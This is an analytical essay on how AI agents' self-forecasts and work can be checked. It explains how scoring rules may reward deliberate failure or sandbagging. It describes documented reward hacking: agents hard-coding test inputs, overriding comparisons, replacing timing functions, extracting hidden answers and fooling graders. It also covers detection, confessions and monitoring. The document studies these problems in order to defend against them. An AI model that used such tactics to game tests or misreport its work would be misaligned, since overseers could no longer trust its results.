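Companies faced this problem with human forecasters before they had AI agents. In corporate prediction markets, employees trade on questions such as whether a new factory will open by the end of the quarter, and some of them may be able to influence the outcome. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses such cases. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) points out that a market on whether a product will be released could give staff a reason to sabotage the release. It identifies which scoring rules avoid this and finds that such rules can cost much more when there are many forecasters.

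In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, much like an agent that chooses how to do a job and forecasts how it will go. They prove that a scoring rule gives the expert no reason to mislead only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

The Brier score with a reward of 1 has this form. If y is 1 when the engine passes and 0 when it doesn't, and q is the forecast, the agent receives

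y − (q − y)² = 2qy − q²

In effect, an agent that forecasts a probability q that the engine will pass buys 2q shares for a total of q², and each share pays 1 if the engine passes. A forecast of 70% buys 1.4 shares for 0.49. Each additional share costs more than the last. The agent does best to stop buying when the price of another share equals the engine's true chance of passing, so the size of its purchase reveals that chance.

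With a smaller reward, the number of shares becomes 2q − (1 − b), which is negative for low forecasts, so the agent is then betting against its own work. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no expert should be able to profit from the project's failure, even when the company consults several experts.

An auction can also give the agent a stake in success. *MarketBench* (2026) calculates the lowest price at which an agent should take a job as

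(token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

where the penalty is what the agent pays if it fails. Suppose the tokens cost $2 and the penalty is $5. An agent with a 70% chance should bid $5. If it claimed a 90% chance, it would bid about $2.78, and if it then got the job for $4, it would lose 70 cents on average. Failing on purpose would cost it more. *MarketBench* calculated the bids from probabilities that the models had already stated, so it did not test whether they would bid strategically.

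### Results that are easy to predict

Range forecasts can tempt an agent in a different way, by rewarding it for withholding its best work. Suppose the agent predicts a speedup of 20% to 25%, then finds a way to reach 35%. Under the interval score for an 80% range, where lower is better, delivering the faster engine would score 105, and slowing it down to 25% would score 5. The agent could do better still by returning the original engine and predicting a speedup of exactly zero.

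Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this problem is general. In one of their examples, the best action can lead to any of several equally likely outcomes, while a poor action always leads to one bad outcome. An expert paid for accurate predictions will recommend the poor action because its result is certain. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that training an AI system on such a score would teach it to suggest actions that are easy to predict instead of actions its developers want.

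The company can reward an accurate forecast of the average speedup without this side effect. The formula 2qy − q² still works if y is the measured speedup and q is the predicted one. An agent that predicted 25% would receive 0.0625 for delivering 25% and 0.1125 for delivering 35%, so it has no reason to hold back. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule with this property can't also reward the agent for honestly reporting how uncertain the result is. A company that wants predicted ranges should record them but leave them out of the agent's reward.

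Choosing between plans based on an agent's forecasts can also reward dishonesty. Suppose the company asks about two designs and builds whichever the agent rates higher. The agent thinks a new index has a 60% chance of meeting the target and a new cache has 10%. If it reports those numbers, the company builds the index and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it instead says 5% for the index, the company builds the cache and never tests the false forecast, and the agent's expected score improves to 0.09. Oesterheld and Conitzer credit Othman and Sandholm with first pointing out this kind of problem, in 2010.

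Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found a remedy, which Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. The company sometimes builds the lower-rated design, say 5% of the time, and divides the agent's score by the probability of the choice it made. A forecast for the rarely chosen design then counts twenty times as much when the company builds it. On average, each forecast affects the score as if the company had built both designs, and the false forecast of 5% would add about 0.30 to the agent's expected score. The drawbacks are that the company sometimes builds a design it expects to be worse, and that a single unlucky result can dominate the agent's record. The method also assumes that the forecaster doesn't build the design, since a builder could still fail on purpose.

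### Forecasts that affect the work

A forecast can change the outcome even if the agent always tries its hardest. Suppose the company gives more computing time to jobs with higher forecasts, and every extra 10 points in the forecast raise the chance of success by 5 points. A forecast of 60% leads to a 60% chance, so it is accurate, and its expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected score of 0.20. The agent gets its best expected score by overstating its chances by 20 points.

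*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule has this weakness for some kinds of influence. In the paper's simulations of simple invented settings, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the company likes, provided the influence is limited. However, such a rule is impractical because it has to penalise the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can achieve this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simpler class of rules for yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits.

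In the database example, the company can avoid the problem by sealing the forecast until the job is finished, so that the people who assign computing time can't see it. The company can't do this when it needs the forecast to decide which jobs get computing time.

### Easy, vague and missing predictions

An agent can look like a good forecaster without sabotaging its work, by choosing what to predict or by influencing which predictions are scored.

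| Strategy | The database agent's version | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low target | Predicts "at least 5% faster" when it expects 30% | The company sets the target |
| Vague wording | Predicts "noticeably faster" | A program that will give the verdict, fixed beforehand |
| Trivial prediction | Predicts that the engine will compile | Credit only for beating an independent forecast |
| Abstention | Forecasts only the jobs it is sure about | A forecast required for every job |
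| Abandoned run | Stops work when the engine looks likely to miss | A missing result counts as "no" |

If an agent sets its own target, rewarding success gives it more reason to choose a low one, such as a 1% speedup. The company should therefore write the question, including the target. If it doesn't know what target would be reasonable, it can ask the agent for the chances of reaching speedups of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

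Vague wording is easiest to catch before the work starts. The company can run the scoring program on a few imaginary results, such as an engine that is faster on average but slower on a tenth of the queries. If the program can't return a verdict, or returns one that the company would reject, the question needs rewriting.

An agent can hide a bad prediction among trivial ones. An agent that fails after forecasting 80% scores 0.64, but if it also makes ten correct predictions at 99%, its average falls to about 0.06. Comparing each forecast with a reference forecast removes most of this benefit, because an independent forecaster would also give an engine a 99% chance of compiling. *MarketBench* compares models' forecasts with the base rate for this purpose, and *Foresight Arena* similarly compares them with market prices.

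When the agent controls the outcome, though, scoring it against another forecaster gives it more reason to fail on purpose. Suppose an independent forecaster gives the job a 90% chance of success and the agent knows its chance is 50%. The agent receives a success reward of 1 if the engine passes, plus the amount by which its Brier score beats the other forecaster's. Honest work earns an expected 0.5 from the success reward and 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 from the comparison, for a total of 0.66. Failing on purpose and stating 0% earns 0.81, because the agent's Brier score is then 0 and the other forecaster's is 0.81. The success reward would have to be at least 2 to prevent this in every case.

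*Joint Scoring Rules* also proposes having forecasters compete for scores that add up to zero, so that making an outcome easier for everyone to predict helps nobody. This works when the forecasters know equally well what will happen, but only the database agent knows whether it plans to fail.

An agent can also improve its score without any extra skill by skipping hard questions. Suppose it has a 95% chance of success on half its jobs and a 50% chance on the other half. Honest forecasts on all of them would average about 0.15, and forecasting only the easy half would improve the average to about 0.05. The company can prevent this by giving every missing forecast the worst possible score. The rule should also cover each part of a prediction, to close gaps like those Wu's Kepler harness allows.

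Sometimes the company wants an agent to turn down a job it will probably fail. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring scheme for this, which Kalai and colleagues proposed for questions that a model may decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and an agent with a 70% chance of being right should decline. The company still has to record each refusal, or it won't know how much work the agent avoided.

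Abandoned runs distort an agent's record most when they aren't counted. Suppose the agent gives each of ten jobs an 80% chance of success, and five succeed. If it abandons four of the five failures and nobody counts them, its record shows five successes out of six, with an average Brier score of 0.14 instead of the 0.34 it would get with all ten jobs included. Counting a missing result as "no" corrects this, but an agent that has forecast 0% can then get a perfect score by quitting, so the company still needs to reward success enough to discourage this.

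### Targets that rise with past results

A company might naturally make each new target equal to the agent's best result so far. Suppose the first target is a 25% speedup, and the agent could reach 40% on the first job but only 30% on each of the next two. If it delivers 40% on the first job, the target for the other two becomes 40%, so it misses both and earns only one reward. If it holds back and delivers 30% every time, it earns all three. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a well-known example is the Soviet factory manager who kept output down so that next year's quota would not rise.

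*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) explains that rules which make a forecaster honest about a single question can fail when the forecaster considers the long-term effects of its answers, because it may then mislead people or withhold what it knows. For example, if the company uses the agent's own success rate as the reference forecast, the agent can fail some early jobs to lower the reference and then beat it easily. A reference based on other agents' results, or on jobs finished before the scoring began, would prevent this. An agent that remembers nothing between jobs can't plan such a strategy, but training that rewards results over a series of jobs could still produce it.

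### Using the score to measure or to train

The risk of gaming depends heavily on what the company does with the score. If it only records the score, the agent has no reason to fail on purpose unless its prompt or earlier training has led it to pursue a high score. If the company trains a model on the score, the behaviour can appear without the model planning it. Whenever the model happens to give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it receives a high reward, and training makes that response more common. A company that tests twenty agents and keeps the one with the best forecasting score also selects for this behaviour, though less strongly.

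Tan and colleagues observed this gaming when they trained models on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, and accuracy fell almost to zero. They also saw models answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Rewards that met their conditions for safety resisted this gaming. The tests used mathematics problems and questions about written sources, which are much shorter than an agent's engineering jobs.

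The safe reward also worked when Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. With a reward for correct answers alone, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier score, which makes b equal to 1, left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1% and reduced the calibration error to 0.03. The improvement was smaller on other kinds of questions, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the correctness reward alone.

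So far, only theory predicts that an agent would deliberately fail a long job to make its forecast come true. Models can underperform on purpose for other reasons. In *Propensities Please* (2026), Kimi K2.6 did so on 43% of data-analysis questions when told that high scores would count as a sign of danger, and on none without that warning. An agent planning to fail in order to match its forecast would predict failure, but Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' forecasts of their own work are usually too high. Some forecasts are too low, however. In *MarketBench*, six models passed between 75% and 81% of their tasks, and one of them had given itself an average chance of only 61%. That model may simply have been underconfident.

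There is also little evidence that agents use the simpler strategies on purpose. Kepler's agents could leave predictions out, but Wu does not show that they did so to avoid being wrong. A weak experiment contract in Chen's EviBound system shows that easy targets can pass review, but not that an agent chose them to protect its score. Holding back a good result to fit a forecast, or to keep the next target low, is only a theoretical possibility for now.

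A company could test for deliberate failure by giving two groups of agents the same kinds of jobs and rewarding only one group for accurate forecasts. It would tell both groups that it will record their forecasts. If the rewarded group succeeds less often, the reward is probably lowering performance. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 60% would take about 280 jobs in each group.

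## What makes an automatic checker trustworthy?

A forecast's score is only as good as the verdict behind it. Suppose the program that times the database engine wrongly fails 20% of the engines that meet the target and wrongly passes 5% of those that miss it. An agent that gives its work a 70% chance, and is right to, will get a "yes" in only

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 57.5%

of such jobs. It will look overconfident because of the program's mistakes. Agents can also cause such mistakes, by finding the tests or tampering with the program that runs them.

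### Tests the agent can't see

An agent that can read its tests can write code that passes them without doing the job, and somebody normally has to read the code to tell whether it did. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the need to read the code by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the changed test required 3. They told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore shows that the agent broke the instructions, and a program can count the passes.

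GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent short problems. In a second version, the tests required two incompatible results. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in this version, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. These are 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Hiding the tests cut these passes almost to zero. It also lowered agents' scores on the ordinary tasks, probably because tests help agents understand what the user wants. A company can avoid that loss by supplying practice cases and keeping a separate hidden set, as OWE-Bench does.

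Tests can also leak before the work begins. SWE-bench Verified doesn't show agents its tests, but it takes its problems from public code, which AI developers use to train models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks. In one task, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the instructions did not require. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had added it.

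### A grader the agent can't reach

If the database engine runs in the same process as the timer, the agent can alter the timer. Zhong and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which models such as o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by replacing the time function to trick the scoring program. An engine that did this could make the measured speedup any number the agent chose.

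Making the test files read-only stops agents from editing them, but the tests still have to run the agent's code. In one ImpossibleBench task, a test compared a value from GPT-5's code with two different pieces of text. GPT-5 had made that value count as equal to any text, so both comparisons succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how many times a test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

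The company should therefore run the engine on a separate machine, keep the clock on another, and save the query results as plain data before comparing them with results from a trusted engine. The agent also must not have access to the expected answers. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the answer. The isolation has to withstand sustained attempts to get around it. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents spent days trying to trick their evaluation's scorer, as Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

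### Work frozen before scoring

If an agent can submit, see the result and submit again, it can use the hidden test for practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Even ordinary feedback can increase cheating. Letting agents resubmit in ImpossibleBench raised the average pass rate on normal tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. It is safer to give feedback only on practice cases and run the hidden test once, on a version the agent can no longer change.

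The company also has to decide beforehand how to score a cheating attempt. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating it had detected.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
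| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, with the same model and the same runs. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it did not do as required. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as failures seems the most sensible choice, although a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

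If the database agent is caught trying to cheat, the question should be scored as "no" rather than annulled, though no rule can deal with undetected cheating.

An agent also needs an honest alternative to cheating when it thinks a test is wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

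### Tests that accept good work and reject bad work

An agent that says a test is faulty may be right. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details the instructions didn't mention. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for features that weren't in the problem description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together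 and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but these faults remained.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro and later audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 as broken. Engineers reviewed the same tasks, five to each, and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI has an interest in finding strict tests because they make its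 own models look worse, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels that older benchmark "Flawed".

The engineers judged that 9.4% of all the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient and could pass an incomplete fix. The best models now pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of it is broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests are lenient or because the models guess what the strict tests require.

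These faults also affect evidence about forecasting. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to show that agents overestimate their success. Suppose 30 of those tasks were broken and correct work was marked wrong on all 30, the most favourable assumption for the agents. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate would rise from 27% to 57%, close to its average forecast of 61%. GPT's would rise to 65%, against a forecast of 73%, and Gemini's to 52%, against 77%. All three would still be overconfident, but the size of the effect is less certain than it looked.

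A company can look for faults in its checker by running it on work whose quality it already knows. The unchanged database engine should get a "no", as should a fast engine that drops a row from its results. An engine known to be 40% faster should get a "yes", preferably in two versions written in different ways. Zhong and colleagues ran a similar check on their altered SWE-bench tests, which a language model had written. Each test was supposed to fail both the original fix and the unmodified program. In 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value, at least one of the two passed, so they discarded those tasks.

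### Can anyone tell that a record is wrong?

A check on whether the agent ran its tests depends on the agent's log, unlike a hidden test of the engine's speed. The harness writes that log. *Hearsay* found that SWE-agent's records sometimes left out tool calls, and it also measured whether a reader can tell when a record is wrong.

The researchers copied 115 records of coding runs and removed, invented, or altered one message in each copy, for instance by turning a failed test into a pass. Three models and a panel of people then judged whether each record was genuine, without seeing the other version.

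| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, largely because it flagged so many records, including unaltered ones. If a tenth of all records were altered, fewer than one in five of the records it flagged would be altered, compared with about half of those Sonnet flagged. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so cruder falsifications might be easier to catch.

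Missing messages were especially hard to notice. In a separate test, Sonnet judged 7 of 14 records with an omitted reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The models correctly identified what had gone wrong in a run in 74% to 91% of cases, but they overestimated how well the record supported their answers. They said that something other than the agent's own words backed up their evidence 18 to 55 percentage points more often than it did.

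Comparing the record with a second log worked far better. The researchers' sandbox kept its own log of every message between harness and model, and of every process that ran. A program looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two. In an early trial, using only exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. Adding exceptions after reading the records reduced this to one, but that proves little because the new exceptions were chosen to fit those records. The researchers therefore committed to the rules in advance for a new set of runs, driven by GPT-5.5. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 genuine records. It correctly reported missing messages in 15 of the genuine records, because SWE-agent had dropped them.

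A harness could also send the model a false message, which would then appear in both logs. The researchers tested this by changing failed test results into passes before the model saw them. The process log still held each test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. None of these runs lasted more than seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on jobs that take hours. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

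### Did the agent need its experiments?

A sound checker can show that the new engine is faster, but not that the agent's six hours of experiments helped produce it. Another agent might have written an equally fast engine just by reading the source code. Ning and colleagues designed their Discovery Certification Protocol, published in September 2026, to test whether an agent's experiments contributed to its result.

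The protocol begins with the registration, frozen output and baseline comparison described earlier. If the output passes, with a score of x on sealed data, the people running the protocol give the same task to 96 fresh agents, called challengers. Each challenger has the same model, a registered budget and the same starting information, plus every web page that the first agent read. It doesn't get the first agent's history and can't make new measurements, but it may use any valid method. It "recovers" the result if it scores at least x − ε, where ε is a small tolerance fixed in advance. A single recovery refutes the claim that the result depended on the experiments.

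If nobody recovers it, the protocol calculates how likely a recovery could still be. When each challenger has a chance p of success, all 96 fail with probability (1 − p)^96. Setting this equal to 0.01 and solving for p gives

1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 0.047

If a challenger's true chance of succeeding were above 4.7%, all 96 would fail less than 1% of the time. Ning and colleagues had set the limit at 5%, and showing that the chance is below this limit takes at least 90 challengers. With 30, the upper bound would have been 14%.

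Failures are informative only if the challengers could have submitted a good answer. To check this in the SQLite trial, Ning and colleagues ran 45 control agents that received a known solution or a simple task and had to submit the right file. All 45 succeeded. This shows that the submission system worked, but gives little information about how well the challengers searched.

The two main audits on real data used measurements of yacht performance and of radar signals from the ionosphere. The agent had to work out how four on-off choices in a data analysis, such as whether to rescale the data, affected the result. Of the 16 possible combinations, the agent started with the results for two, could measure eight more, and had to predict the other six. Its score depended on how well the full table of 16 results showed the effect of changing each choice.

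| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score needed for a recovery | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best of 96 challengers | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Eight measurements added, no predictions by the agent | 0.299 | 0.426 |
| Fresh runs with measurements that reached the required score | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The challengers' failure is not very surprising, because they had to guess 14 entries while the agent had to guess only 6. But the measurements alone would not have reached the required score either, so the agent's predictions did contribute.

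Both results pass this stage, called Core, which means that a fresh agent with this model and budget, working without measurements, would be unlikely to match the score. The original agent might still fail to repeat its result. When Ning and colleagues started fresh agents from the beginning and let them measure, only 9 of 30 reached the required score on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the ionosphere data. A company that wanted the finished table could accept it, but one that planned to use the agent for similar work would care more about those success rates.

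A pass also doesn't rule out an easier route. If each challenger had a 1% chance of recovering a result, there would still be a 38% chance that all 96 failed. The 4.7% bound applies to a single attempt, so if the true chance were that high, someone who ran 20 fresh agents would have about a 62% chance of at least one success. A stronger model might recover the result on its first try, and the protocol doesn't check whether anyone had already found it.

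An optional later stage, called Evidence, tests whether the measurements improve the outcome. It gives real measurements to one group of agents and uninformative replies to another. None of the 30 agents given uninformative replies reached the required score on either dataset, but both audits were still inconclusive. The estimated benefits were too uncertain to meet the registered standard, and in the yacht audit an agent had also altered a file it was supposed to leave alone.

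The protocol can return a negative verdict. In a development test with a packing puzzle, the agent scored 0.935, but a challenger found two valid solutions that scored 0.936, which refuted the agent's claim. The verdict also depends on the rules. In an audit on photographs of dried beans, a challenger created an extra file, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. Ning and colleagues relaxed the rule after seeing the challengers' scores, and the audit then passed. They call that pass exploratory and publish the original decision beside it.

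No audit has led to a formal certificate, because none has yet had the independent countersignature that the protocol requires.

### Do hidden tests wear out?

Critics often say that hidden tests don't stay hidden and cost too much to replace. The first criticism is true of any test that many developers use. ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* calls its main test set for leading models "semi-private" because the foundation has to send the tasks to the companies that run those models. The companies must agree not to keep the data, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time.

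It responds by releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. It could also mean that a model has become good enough to do nearly all the tasks in both sets.

A company testing its own database has an advantage because its users produce new queries every day. It can draw 500 of them after each job and never use them again. Each new set may be harder than the last, but the comparison stays fair because the company runs both the old and new engines on it. If the old engine takes 100 seconds to run the set and the new one takes 81, ten runs of each take about half an hour.

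Cost is a stronger objection to the Discovery Certification Protocol. In the SQLite trial, the agent's own work cost about 30 cents and the complete audit cost $61.13, roughly 200 times as much. Most of the audit money went to the later stages and the controls, but running 96 challengers, each with the database agent's six-hour limit, could still take 576 hours of agent time. Such an audit might be worthwhile for a major scientific claim, but a hidden test of the finished work is usually enough for routine engineering.

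Writing good tests also takes a lot of work, as the SWE-bench audits show, and skilled reviewers can miss faults. But OpenAI says models now make those faults much easier to find, because they can inspect tests and failed attempts in more depth than was practical before.

### When only a model can grade the work

Suppose the company also wants a guide to the new engine. A program can run every command in the guide and check that every setting exists, but it can't check whether the explanations are clear. A language model can judge clarity, provided the company fixes the choice of model, the instructions and the pass mark beforehand and keeps them from the agent.

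Trusting a grader also requires knowing how often it is wrong. ImpossibleBench helps measure this for cheating detection, because its tasks can't be passed honestly, so every pass is a known case of cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made a program prefer an outdated setting because the altered test required it. It described this as "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted the explanation. If a grader catches half of all cheating and never accuses honest work, and one job in ten involves cheating, then about one in nineteen of the jobs it clears will still involve cheating.

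Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *Hearsay* used models from three vendors to grade answers about faults and required two to agree. Three people who regraded a sample were stricter than the models, so the models may all tend to be lenient.

If the company has measured the grader's error rates, it can correct an average over many jobs, though not a single verdict. When the grader fails a share f of good work and passes a share g of bad work, the true success rate is

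(observed pass rate − g) / (1 − f − g)

With the faulty timing program's error rates of 20% and 5%, the correction turns an observed rate of 57.5% back into 70%. It stops working once agents learn what the grader misses, because the grader will then pass more of their bad work than it did when the company measured g.

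## How do other ways of checking compare?

The hidden test showed that the new database engine was 19% faster on queries the agent had never seen. It didn't show whether the agent had run the correctness tests before reporting "all tests pass", or whether anybody could maintain the code. If a company receives such a report without having arranged a test in advance, it has to check the report some other way.

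### A second model reads the log

The company can give the agent's report and log to another model and ask which claims the log doesn't support. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the earlier conversation and tool calls, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its checks follow the categories of false claims that Yang and colleagues found in real reports, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked it only to find any unfaithful claims.

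The comparison between FaithDetector and the plain request used 419 reports from ordinary development work, and 2,356 claims from 409 of them could be scored. FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the plain request. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.71 to 15.49 points.

F1 combines precision (the share of a checker's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of false claims it finds):

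F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of two such figures, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims. A checker that labelled every claim faithful would judge 79% of these claims correctly, because most were faithful, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | False or unsupported claims caught, out of 484 | Missed | False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims |
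|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Plain request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector therefore missed about one bad claim for every six or seven reports and raised about one false alarm for every ten reports. In one report, it detected that a list described as having "infinite scroll" really had a "Load more" button, which the plain request missed. In another, it raised a false alarm because nobody had confirmed that a file existed, though an installation command normally creates that file. The scores treat the researchers' labels as correct, so they would not reveal any mistakes that the detector shares with those labels.

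Confident language can also sway model judges. Yang and colleagues cite Advani's finding that judges may rely on an agent's confident closing words. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated a software environment learned to add assurances of success to its simulated tool outputs. A judge gave it higher scores even though it had not become more accurate. Training an agent against FaithDetector could similarly teach it to write false claims that the detector misses.

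Fixed rules can't be swayed by an agent's wording, but they may miss more cheats than a model judge does. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on short problems from ImpossibleBench, which an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing code that handled a particular input as a special case. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as judge, caught all 55, while rules applied to the log and files caught 27. The rules checked for values copied from the tests, so they missed special cases written in other ways. However, these cheats were obvious, and earlier model judges did much worse on ImpossibleBench's larger tasks.

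A model reading the database agent's log could notice that the agent edited the engine after its last test run, or that it timed the old engine from a cold start and the new one with the data in memory. The model can't learn from the log how next month's queries will run. The company also pays for the model to read six hours of activity, and has to trust the model and trust that the log is complete.

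### The agent confesses

Asking the agent takes less work. While they worked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats in Ghosh's tests. When Ghosh then asked for a final report, including anything the user should know, all three models admitted every cheat. One wrote that its code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Other agents may admit less. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cheating episodes by five models. In 97% of them the agent knew what it was doing, but what it told the user varied widely by model.

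OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to make such admissions. After the model answers, it receives a separate request for a confession. The model then lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A grader scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

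In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to produce honest confessions. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. A denial might also have a 50% chance of fooling the confession grader. But the model can easily point to the line of code that contains the trick, and the grader can easily check it. If an admission convinces the grader more than half the time, it gets more reward on average than a denial.

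OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same grader scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in a fifth of its responses, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

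OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from genuine confusion. The database agent might therefore confess to tuning its engine to the sample queries, but not to two failed tests it had overlooked. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list but not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

The follow-up used an improved version of the training, which made the model more likely to connect its bad behaviour with a broken instruction. Results got worse on one test, in which a high score would stop the model's deployment. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score.

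Confession training also has to avoid harming the agent's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest persona in an add-on that stays switched off while the main model works. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) teaches agents to use a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave. Customers usually have to rely on the developer for this kind of training, but they can request a final report at almost no cost.

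### Reasoning and model internals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this chain of thought for signs that an agent knows its report is false. Such monitoring could show that the database agent had noticed the failed tests, but it could not reveal a mistake the agent was unaware of. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI thinks chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

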